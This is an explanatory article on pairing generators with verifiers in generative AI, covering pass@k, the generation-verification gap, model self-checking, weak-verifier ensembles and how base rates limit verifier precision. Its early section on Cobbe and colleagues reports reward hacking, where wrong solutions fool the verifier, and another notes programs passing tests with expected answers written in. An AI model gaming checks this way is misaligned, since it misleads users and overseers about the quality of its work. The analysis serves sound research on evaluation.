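# Generators and verifiers in generative AI: the trade-off between novelty and reliability

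## What are a generator and a verifier, and what count as novelty and reliability?

Generative AI systems produce prose, computer code, proofs and designs, and some of their output is wrong, so many developers pair a generator with a verifier. The generator is the model or program that proposes candidate outputs. The verifier is anything that scores, accepts or rejects a candidate, such as a proof checker, a test suite, another neural network or a person. This pairing makes the answers that reach the user more reliable, but it can also narrow their range, because a good but unfamiliar candidate may get a low score and never reach the user.

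### Generate and test

In AI's first two decades, researchers defined a problem by a generator of possible solutions and a test that any solution has to pass. They called the method generate and test. To solve AX + B = CX + D for X, the crudest generator tries numbers one after another and substitutes each into the equation. A better one subtracts CX and B from both sides and divides by A − C. Part of the test is built into this second generator, which can only take steps that keep the equation true, so it doesn't need a second try.

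A chess program can identify checkmate with certainty, but nobody could write a generator of winning strategies, so early programs generated legal moves and scored them with rough, often mistaken estimates of which side was ahead. Psychologists describe human creative work in similar stages. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people search memory and recombine what they find, then examine the resulting ideas for novelty and effectiveness.

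The form of generator and verifier now common with language models goes back to work at OpenAI. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) wanted models to solve school mathematics problems that take between two and eight steps of arithmetic. The models of the time wrote a solution from left to right and could not go back to correct a mistake, so one early error often made the rest of the solution wrong. Making the models larger did not look like a practical fix by itself. By a rough extrapolation, a model fine-tuned (trained further) on example solutions would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest model in the study had.

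Cobbe and colleagues instead trained a second model to check the first model's solutions. They fine-tuned a generator for two passes through about 7,500 training problems, drew 100 solutions from it for each problem, and labelled a solution correct if its final answer was correct. They then used these labels to train a verifier, itself a language model, to output the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. They equated the gain from adding a verifier with that from a thirtyfold increase in model size.

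Those models are long obsolete, but some of the side findings still matter to anyone who builds such a pair. The solve rate rose with the number of candidates up to about 400 per problem, then fell. The authors attributed the drop to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which a large enough pool will contain. This is an early case of reward hacking, in which the verifier's score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so the authors suspected that their verifiers often relied on coarse cues and rarely checked the reasoning thoroughly.

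### Kinds of verifier

An exact checker is a verifier whose verdict follows from applying a formal rule or running a computation. A fallible judge is a verifier that can be wrong about the property it checks.

Proof checkers are the most exact verifiers. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Once Lean accepts a proof, almost the only remaining doubts are about the theorem's statement. Lean doesn't test whether the statement expresses what its author meant, or whether it is trivial or already known.

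Test suites run a candidate program and compare its results with the expected ones. The verdict is exact for the inputs tried but doesn't cover any others, so a program can pass with a bug in it, or with the expected answers written into the code. Rules that compare a model's final answer with a stored one can make the opposite error, rejecting a correct answer even when they run exactly as written. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a rule that fails to match "2 hours" with "120 minutes". *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) lists simulators among the sources of feedback on AI-generated hypotheses. Simulators are a borderline case because the program runs exactly as written, but the physics or chemistry inside it only approximates the real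 thing.

A reward model, such as the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, is a neural network trained on examples of good and bad work to output a score. Outcome reward models rate only the final result, while process reward models rate each step of the reasoning. Outcome labels are easy to produce from an answer key, but Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning still gets a good label. Step-by-step labels require human annotators or some substitute for them. V and colleagues report that many systems count a step as correct if a model can still reach the right answer from it within a fixed number of attempts. Both kinds of model learn to score from their training examples, so their scores are less reliable for candidates unlike any of those examples.

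A language model can also act as a judge without special training. Given a candidate and a question, such as whether the argument holds, it writes a critique and a verdict. This works for almost any subject and produces reasons that a person can inspect. But V and colleagues found that such judges often do worse on reasoning benchmarks than verifiers trained for the task.

Human judges can assess whether the result serves its intended purpose, but they are slow and expensive, they disagree, and they can be wrong about the most important ideas. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, recalls the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands.

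The less exact verifiers in this range can judge more kinds of output. Lean accepts or rejects only formal proofs, while a person can give an opinion on a poem or a research plan.

### Three uses of a verdict

The simplest use of a verifier is to select among finished outputs. In best-of-N, the system draws N candidates and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest; Cobbe and colleagues mostly used N = 100. In rejection sampling, the verifier gives only a yes or no, and the system draws candidates until one is accepted or the budget runs out. Selection can also be combined with voting. Cobbe and colleagues got better results when they took a vote among the final answers of several top-scoring solutions. The best number of solutions to include in the vote was three to five out of 100, and about 30 out of 3,200.

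A verifier can also guide a search before any output is complete. The generator writes several possible next steps, a process reward model scores them, and the system continues only from the promising ones. This saves the computation needed to finish bad solutions. But a low score at an early step rules out every solution that would have started from it, so nobody can inspect those solutions.

Training changes the generator, while selection and search leave it as it was. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the generator attempts problems, a verifier marks the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the generator so that outputs like the successful ones become more probable. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler related method, developers keep only the attempts that reached a correct answer and train a model further on those. The verifier's influence, including the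 effect of its mistakes, stays in the model even after developers remove the verifier. If a verifier wrongly rejects an unusual method during selection, the system loses one candidate, but the same error during training can make the method rarer in everything the model later writes.

### Counting successes and errors

The base rate, p, is the share of a generator's candidates for a given task that are correct. It equals pass@1, the chance that a single candidate is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k candidates is correct. If the candidates are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

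pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1, the probability that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A user who cannot tell which tries succeeded gains nothing from this, because a random pick from the ten is still right only 10% of the time. A perfect verifier would raise the user's chance of getting a correct output from 10% to about 65%, and a real one achieves part of that gain. The generation-verification gap is how much the outputs improve when a verifier selects among them.

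For large k, pass@k measures coverage, the share of problems the generator can solve at all. Average pass@1 can mislead about coverage. Suppose a generator solves each of a benchmark's ten problems with probability 0.1 on each attempt. Then pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 65%. If the generator instead always solves one problem and never solves the other nine, pass@1 is still 10%, but pass@10 is also 10%, and drawing more samples won't raise it.

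Cobbe and colleagues, who call the same quantity test@N, found that coverage shrank during training. As they fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter generator for longer, its success rate with one guess improved fairly steadily, but its success rate with 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes through the data and then dropped. They stopped after two passes because the model grew overconfident with further training and its solutions became too similar.

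A verifier can make two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, and the false rejection rate, m, is the share of correct candidates that it rejects. Both rates depend on what "correct" means. In one example from Cobbe and colleagues, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with a correct final answer but a faulty explanation. Judged by the answer key, this is a false rejection, but a teacher who cares about the reasoning would call the low score right, as Cobbe and colleagues did.

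Without a verifier, reliability is pass@1. With one, the user cares mostly about verifier precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Verifier precision depends on p as well as on f and m, so a verifier that is trustworthy on easy tasks may be less trustworthy on hard ones. High verifier precision is also not enough, because a verifier that rejects nearly everything may achieve it and leave the user with almost no output.

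### Novelty and creativity

None of these quantities measures newness. A proof checker accepts a proof of the Pythagorean theorem as readily as a proof of a new result. Colin (2017), in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, points out that originality is always relative to a context (some group or history) and that effectiveness is always relative to a norm. So anyone who calls an output novel has to specify the group or history to which it is new.

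Boden calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who had it, and historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody had it before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the example of Newton's calculus, which would count as P-creative even if Leibniz had invented it first. With generative AI, novelty can also be judged relative to the user, since an explanation may be new to the person who asked for it but already appear in textbooks.

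"New to the model" can mean new relative to its previous outputs or new relative to its training data. A sentence that a model memorised in training but has never output is new only in the first sense. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) chose to study P-creativity, or novelty to the model, because novelty to the world is nearly impossible to confirm. The exceptions are a few known open problems, such as mathematical conjectures, whose solutions can be checked. Novelty to the model, they write, requires only a record of its previous behaviour. They also argue that the distinction between the two kinds of novelty is collapsing as models absorb more of what humanity knows. Their first argument concerns novelty relative to previous outputs, but the second holds only for novelty relative to the training data.

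Boden observes that a computer can combine familiar concepts in new ways indefinitely, but that it is hard to generate and prune the combinations so that many of them are valuable. Kant had already warned of "original nonsense". Psychologists therefore use a standard definition of creativity with two parts, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger summed up in 2012 as originality and effectiveness. Colin notes that they left open who judges each part. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, prefers three criteria modelled on those for a patent, which exclude anything obvious to a skilled practitioner. Some philosophers drop the value condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison Hills and Alexander Bird hold that an elaborate torture device could be creative even if it failed as a method of torture. The standard definition is more useful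 for systems that pair a generator with a verifier, because the verifier usually tests effectiveness and leaves originality to the generator.

Novelty is hard to establish, so researchers often measure diversity instead, meaning how much a generator's outputs for one prompt differ from each other. A common method represents each output's meaning as a list of numbers and averages the distance between all pairs. Albalak and colleagues distinguish diversity from deviation, which is the average distance between one output and a reference set, such as a standard model's responses to the same prompt. An output can therefore be unusual for its generator but not new to other people.

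A generator's outputs can have either diversity or novelty without the other. If someone asks a model for the opening of a story a hundred times, the results may vary widely around familiar themes, so diversity is high even though no single opening would surprise a reader. A generator that prints the same unprecedented proof a hundred times has no diversity, but the proof is still new. Diversity is a reasonable proxy for novelty because a wider spread makes it more likely that some output is unfamiliar. However, noise also scores high on it, since random strings of letters differ greatly from each other. Albalak and colleagues deal with this by discarding every output that deviates too little or falls below a quality threshold before they measure the spread of the rest.

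## When is checking easier than producing, and how much does a verifier add?

For many tasks, checking an answer takes less work than finding one, which is the usual reason for adding a verifier. For other tasks, checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, and a verifier without that knowledge adds almost nothing.

### Why checking is often easier

Checking a finished Sudoku grid is easier than filling one in. The checker only has to look for repeated digits in each row, column and box. The solver has to search, because an empty cell may have several possible digits and a wrong choice may cause no conflict until many cells later. Factoring is similar. Splitting a large number into two factors can take an enormous amount of computation, but testing a proposed pair takes one multiplication. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the invention of algorithms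 as another example, because running a new program and measuring its speed is far simpler than designing it.

Complexity theory has a precise version of this contrast. A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. Sudoku, generalized to grids of any size, is among the hardest problems in NP.

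*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls the advantage that comes from search computational, and distinguishes it from a factual and an aesthetic advantage. In the factual case, people often recognise a name that they could not recall, and language models may have a similar asymmetry. To give a yes-or-no verdict, a model chooses between two words, but to state a fact it has to pick the right word from its whole vocabulary, several times in a row. In the aesthetic case, readers can recognise great prose without being able to write it.

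Unlike a verifier, a generator also has to divide its probability among all the correct answers. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to name a noble gas. There are seven correct answers, but the model will produce "helium" far more often than "oganesson" because people write about helium more. A good verifier accepts both. A verifier can therefore, in principle, approve correct answers that its generator hardly ever produces, which is useful to anyone who wants unfamiliar ones.

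However, checking is not always easier than producing. In *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, Gutiérrez (2026) observes that some false claims are easy to catch because they break a rule of arithmetic or syntax or contradict a cited document, while spotting others takes essentially the same expertise as producing the right answer. A reader who doesn't know when a treaty was signed cannot tell a wrong date from the right one just by reading it closely. The argument from P and NP shows that a quick checking procedure exists, but a language model asked for a verdict may not carry out that procedure correctly.

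### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the question into a measurement. Let J(f) be the average score of generator f's outputs. If a correct output scores 1 and a wrong one 0, J(f) is the average pass@1. A verifier g then rates each output, and a weighting rule w makes the outputs with high ratings more probable. In the simplest case, accepted outputs get weight 1 and rejected outputs get weight 0. The generation-verification gap is the resulting improvement:

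gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f).

In their worked example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The generator writes five answers, three of them correct, for an accuracy of 60%. The verifier accepts two of the three correct answers and one wrong answer, which adds an imaginary bonus. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points. A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the room left for improvement to get the relative gap.

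In one study, base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families each generated 128 answers per question and then checked their own answers. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions or reason at length. On school mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from checking themselves or did slightly worse, even though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in training, provided that the model explained its reasoning before giving a score.

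By contrast, self-checking made little difference to factual recall. The largest Qwen-2 model correctly answered 41% of 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts changed that figure by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model can answer such a question only if it has learned the fact, and that if it hasn't, checking the answer provides no new information.

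| Qwen-2 model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The Sudoku results, from 288 four-by-four puzzles, show that the complexity argument guarantees little when the judge is fallible. Checking such a grid takes a few seconds, but only the largest models gained anything from it. The 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from about 9% to 26%. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' training text contained plenty of checked mathematics but hardly any checked Sudoku, though they admit that they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

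When models checked each other's answers, a verifier with 72 billion parameters raised the accuracy of a generator with half a billion by 24.9 points on school mathematics. Using the smaller model to filter the larger one's answers lowered accuracy by 4.1 points. Filtering helped more with a larger verifier and less with a larger generator, whose remaining errors were harder to detect.

### Recognising facts and recalling them

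Davidson and colleagues found in 2026 that models are often better at verifying facts than at stating them, which seems to contradict the near-zero gap on trivia. To learn how this difference arises in training, they invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a nonexistent disease, because nobody can say how often a real fact occurs in a large model's training data. They wrote ten paraphrases of each fact, trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on the paraphrases, and tested the models after each pass through the data.

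The models learned to judge statements of a fact correctly before they could produce the fact. With more training, the two abilities usually converged. After later training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to judge statements of them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

The last experiment matters most for using a model's memory as a verifier. Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to each invented fact with a new one and continued training. The models then produced the new answer, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. The training data never included a statement that the old answer was now wrong, and real news often doesn't either.

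Tests on much larger models, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3, gave similar results. The questions were about stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers between 2002 and 2024. For events with little coverage, the models could neither state nor recognise the facts. With somewhat more coverage they could recognise them, and with a lot they could also state them. GPT 5.4 gave the correct score for about half of the basketball games from around 2013. When asked to verify scores for these games, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If it checks a correct and a wrong score for the same game separately, and the two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the correct score 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. If a coin toss decides the cases where it accepts both or neither, the correct score is chosen 84% of the time overall.

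These results are compatible with those of Song and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Guessing answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, while a guess at a basketball score is almost always wrong, so higher accuracy on verification doesn't show that filtering would help. The friends also supplied the right answer, whereas a model that filters its own outputs may have no right answer to choose from, and its wrong answers are ones it already found plausible. Davidson and colleagues did not test best-of-N, so their results don't show whether a 2026 model's better recognition of facts can improve its own answers. In their tests, longer reasoning did not meaningfully improve either ability, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

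### When one model checks another

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of verifiers so far. It covers 37 models and nine datasets. Three datasets were synthetic (logic formulas to satisfy, Sudoku puzzles and matrix multiplications). The other six covered school mathematics (the problems that Cobbe and colleagues collected), competition mathematics, common sense, graduate-level science, and general knowledge of the sciences and social sciences. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, which date from 2024 and early 2025. They are small and old by late-2026 standards, so the patterns in the results are more likely than the exact numbers to hold for current models.

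Lu and colleagues argue that a verifier's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate and adds nothing. They propose a measure called verifier gain:

verifier gain = verifier precision − generator accuracy.

If a generator is right half the time and 70% of the answers the verifier accepts are correct, the gain is 20 percentage points. Rejection sampling would improve accuracy by this amount if there were no limit on the number of attempts. Like verifier precision, the gain depends on how often the generator is right, so it describes the generator and verifier together.

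The formula pools all the problems in a dataset, so a verifier can show a gain just by telling easy problems from hard ones. For example, a generator might always solve one problem and never solve another, while a verifier accepts every answer to the first and rejects every answer to the second. Verifier precision is then 100%, generator accuracy is 50% and the gain is 50 points, but redrawing will never solve the second problem.

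Lu and colleagues therefore tested the formula against actual redrawing. They used post-trained versions of the three smallest models from each of the four families (post-training is the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason). They paired each of the 12 as generator with each of the 12 as verifier. For every problem, the generator produced answers until the verifier accepted one, up to ten attempts. If the verifier rejected them all, the system kept the last answer. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three. A developer can therefore use one round of verdicts to estimate the gain and skip the redrawing experiment, which takes more computation.

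The gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked those of another model in the same family, and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

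To see whether similarity was responsible, Lu and colleagues measured how close in meaning two models' solutions to the same problems were. The more similar the generator and verifier, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Among pairs from different families, the gain from verification also fell significantly as similarity rose. A second measure of similarity, the probability that the verifier assigns to the generator's text, gave results in the same direction. A verifier is less likely to notice a mistake it would have made itself. But the evidence is correlational, since the researchers compared existing models and didn't vary similarity by itself. Other differences between families may explain part of the effect.

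The near absence of self-improvement in Qwen3 and DeepSeek models has another possible cause. Their training rewards long reasoning, and they often check their work before answering. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3 outputs and 73% of DeepSeek outputs, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the errors it can detect, a second check will find few more. A keyword search is a crude test, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything, but this explanation would also explain why the larger base models tested by Song and colleagues, which had no such training, did benefit from a separate check.

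Results from Qwen models before and after post-training fit this account. Post-training raised average accuracy as generators by 35.4% for Qwen3 models and 8.2% for Qwen2.5 models. It also made both families accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from checking themselves. But both families, especially Qwen3, became better at verifying answers from other model families.

The gains also varied by task. They were largest for school and competition mathematics, logic formulas and Sudoku. They were smaller for the knowledge datasets, in line with the trivia results of Song and colleagues, because judging an answer took about as much knowledge as giving it. Matrix multiplication resembled the knowledge tasks in this respect, because a model that checks a product by ordinary arithmetic has to do the multiplication again.

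### Hard problems and strong generators

Zhou and colleagues separated the effects of problem difficulty, generator strength and verifier strength on verification. They used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, each as both generator and verifier. The test set had 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions on academic knowledge and 901 on reasoning in ordinary language. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it on average.

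Verifiers rejected more correct answers as problems got harder, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend. This is probably because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. On a hard problem, the verifier's own solution is usually wrong, so a correct answer looks like a mistake. In one problem, Alice and Bob start with bags holding balls of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, correctly answered one third, but GPT-4o rejected the answer. This kind of error is unfortunate for a system that looks for unusual solutions, because correct answers are most valuable on hard problems.

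The generator's strength mainly affected how verifiers treated wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the mathematical errors of Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those of Qwen3-32B, a stronger generator. Weak generators' solutions often contain contradictions that a verifier can find. Strong generators tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the whole solution looks sound. Two verifiers trained for long reasoning also had more trouble with strong generators' errors, though they were better than the others at catching errors on easy problems.

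Stronger verifiers did better on average, but the gain came mostly on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the two success rates (correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected) levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for chance. On some hard multiple-choice questions it fell below chance. A verifier that never finds the right option rejects every correct answer, and it still accepts a wrong answer whenever it chose the same one.

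A good verifier can therefore make up for a weak generator more easily than it can improve a strong one. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 points below the larger Gemma2-27B, but only 2.5 points below it when GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. With a strong generator, or on very easy or very hard problems, replacing a 7-billion-parameter verifier with GPT-4o made little difference, because neither verifier added much. This is a problem for developers who improve their generators but keep the same verifier, because the remaining errors, though rarer, are more convincing.

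### Selecting an answer or solving the problem again

If a verifier works by solving the problem itself, a system may improve only because it contains a better problem solver. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study done partly at Meta, separates this effect from the benefit of selecting among answers, using questions about long videos. The generator, Qwen3.5-27B, received each video and wrote eight answers, with reasoning, to a multiple-choice question. A second model also received the video and picked one of the eight.

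The study measures such a verifier in two ways. The first is its margin over a majority vote, which returns the most frequent of the eight answers and needs no verifier. The second is the Selection Increment, which is the verifier's accuracy when it can see the candidates minus its accuracy when it answers the question without them. A positive increment means the candidates helped.

On the Video-Holmes benchmark, a single answer from the generator was correct 55.6% of the time, and a majority vote among eight answers was correct 58.9% of the time. At least one of the eight was correct for 78.8% of the questions, so a perfect verifier would have scored almost 20 percentage points higher than the vote.

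| Verifier on Video-Holmes | Answering alone | Selecting | Selection Increment (points) | Margin over the vote (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision (weak) | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 | +2.8 |

The weak verifier gained the most from the candidates because it performed so poorly without them, but counting votes would still have worked better than using it. The strong verifiers beat the vote but recovered only a small part of the 20 points. Even that margin is uncertain, because a verifier sometimes chose an option that none of the eight answers contained, and the usual scoring counts this as a successful selection if the option is right. When the researchers counted only correct picks from the candidates and corrected for the number of tests they had run, their strongest margin on Video-Holmes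 was no longer statistically significant.

On TempCompass, another of the five benchmarks, Muse Spark 1.1 beat the vote by almost eight points, but it was about one point more accurate when it answered alone, so the eight candidates used extra compute without improving accuracy. Selection also stopped helping when the vote was very accurate. On VRBench, where the vote was right 91% of the time, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 lowered the accuracy. No verifier beat a vote that was more than roughly 87% accurate, but that threshold comes from only two sets of candidates. On a benchmark where the vote was about 73% accurate, neither strong verifier made a significant difference, and *Selecting or Solving?* does not explain why.

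Weak verifiers can also fail for reasons unrelated to the content. On a five-option benchmark, Phi-3.5-Vision chose the first option up to eight percentage points more often than that option was correct. The study recommends that developers test the majority vote and the verifier separately on a small labelled sample before combining them. If the vote leaves room for improvement, it recommends a verifier that is clearly stronger than the generator and from a different model family, which is consistent with the findings of Lu and colleagues.

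### Combining weak verifiers

A developer without one strong verifier may still have many weak ones. Song and colleagues found that different ways of asking the same model to judge an answer gave only loosely correlated verdicts, and that accuracy usually rose when they kept only the answers that passed every check. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a system called Weaver in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. They use "generation-verification gap" for a different quantity, pass@k minus the accuracy of the selected answers. This is the share of problems for which the generator found a correct answer but the verifier didn't pick it, so a better verifier makes the gap smaller.

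The simplest way to combine verifiers is to average their scores, but this gives a bad verifier as much influence as a good one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues collected 33 reward models and language-model judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that their success rates differed by up to 37.5 points. Weights learned from a full set of correct labels beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points. But such labels are expensive, and weights learned from only 1% of them did much worse.

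Weaver estimates how reliable each verifier is from the pattern of agreement among them. It first turns every score into a yes-or-no vote and discards verifiers that carry too little information. It takes the base rate p from a small labelled sample, often just five to ten questions. Let aᵢ be the share of correct answers that verifier i accepts, and fᵢ its false acceptance rate. If the verifiers make their errors independently, then

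Pr(i accepts) = p·aᵢ + (1 − p)·fᵢ

Pr(i and j both accept) = p·aᵢ·aⱼ + (1 − p)·fᵢ·fⱼ.

The left-hand sides are counts that need no labels. With 33 verifiers there are 66 unknown rates and 561 equations of these two kinds, so the system can search for the rates that best fit the counts. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn the votes on each answer into a probability that the answer is correct. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has no effect on this probability.

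With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, Weaver reached an average accuracy of 87.7% on mathematics and reasoning tasks, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver improved on a single answer by 14.5%, on a majority vote by 13.5% and on plain averaging by 17.1%. The last figure may overstate Weaver's advantage, because in another of their comparisons, weights learned from all the correct labels beat plain averaging by only 7.8%. With an 8-billion-parameter generator, Weaver's improvement over a single answer was 17.9%.

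Running dozens of large verifiers on every candidate takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained one small model, with 400 million parameters, to predict Weaver's combined score. This model kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%.

The weak point of the method is the assumption of independent errors. Language models learn from overlapping data, and Lu and colleagues found that similar models tend to accept each other's mistakes. If all the verifiers accept the same wrong answer, Weaver will take their agreement as evidence that they are reliable. Gutiérrez gives a formula for the limit that such shared blind spots impose. Suppose a fraction c of the wrong answers is invisible to every verifier of a certain kind, and each of n verifiers independently catches a share s of the others. If the system repairs or removes every error that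 at least one verifier catches, the share of the original answers that are still wrong and undetected is

(1 − p)·[c + (1 − c)·(1 − s)ⁿ].

Suppose a generator is wrong 20% of the time, a quarter of its errors are in the blind spot, and each verifier catches half of the other errors that reach it. One verifier reduces undetected errors to 12.5% of outputs and five reduce them to about 5.5%, but adding more verifiers of the same kind can't reduce them below 5%. Only a verifier with different information can do that, such as a model trained on independent data, a human expert, a search of outside documents or a formal proof checker.

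## Why are rare correct answers the hardest to certify?

If a verifier's error rates stay fixed, its approvals become less trustworthy as correct answers become rarer. When nearly all candidates are wrong, the small share of wrong answers it accepts can outnumber the correct answers it accepts. The same problem occurs in screening for rare diseases, where most positive results from a fairly accurate test come from healthy people.

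### How the base rate affects verifier precision

With base rate p, false rejection rate m and false acceptance rate f, correct accepted answers make up p(1 − m) of all candidates and wrong accepted answers make up (1 − p)f. Therefore

verifier precision = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

For example, a verifier might check 10,000 candidate answers, accepting 5% of the wrong ones (f = 0.05) and rejecting 10% of the correct ones (m = 0.1).

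| Base rate p | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verifier precision | f needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 89% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% | 0.01% |

The verifier is the same in every row. To reach 90% precision in the last row, it would need a false acceptance rate of about 0.0001, 500 times lower than its current rate.

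Dividing the accepted correct answers by the accepted wrong ones gives the odds that an accepted answer is correct:

odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × (1 − m)/f.

The last factor is 18 for this verifier, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 18, whatever the base rate. In the bottom row, the verifier cuts 10,000 candidates to about 510 and keeps nine of the ten correct ones. This helps a researcher who can check the remaining candidates by other means, but since only nine of them are correct, someone who trusts a single accepted answer will almost always be wrong.

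A second verifier with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 18 again, if its errors were independent of the first one's. At a base rate of 0.1%, two acceptances would raise the precision to 24% and three to 85%. But real verifiers tend to make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

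A vote among such judges can even lower precision. Suppose that 10% of wrong answers are deceptive and fool each judge 60% of the time, that the other wrong answers fool no judge, and that each judge accepts any correct answer 90% of the time. A single judge then has a false acceptance rate of 6%. The majority of a very large panel accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts every deceptive one, so the false acceptance rate rises to 10%. At a base rate of 10%, verifier precision falls from 62.5% to about 53%. Iyengar proves that, in general, voting lowers precision if it raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

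A verifier's reported precision means little without the base rate of correct answers. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from the Qwen family. It accepted 69% of the wrong steps and rejected about 4% of the correct ones, yet its precision was 89%. These figures imply that about 86% of the steps in the test were correct. If only 10% had been correct, the same error rates would have given a precision of 13%.

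Agrawal and colleagues trace the leniency to the training data. Even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps, so 73% of labelled steps in a widely used dataset are correct, although only 14% of full solutions are. After they retrained the model to rank a correct step above a wrong one in the same context, the false acceptance rate fell to 47%, but the false rejection rate rose to 13%.

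### When novelty lowers the base rate

Correct answers can be new without being rare. Nobody has probably ever written down the product of two random 40-digit numbers, yet a computer calculates it correctly every time. Most short stories that a model writes about a lighthouse keeper are acceptable, and their text is new.

The base rate of correct answers is low when a task is hard for the generator, and tasks that require novel answers often are. An open problem is usually open because the obvious approaches have failed, and a model trained on people's writing is likely to propose those approaches first. A stronger generator may solve the same problem easily, so the base rate depends on both the generator and the problem.

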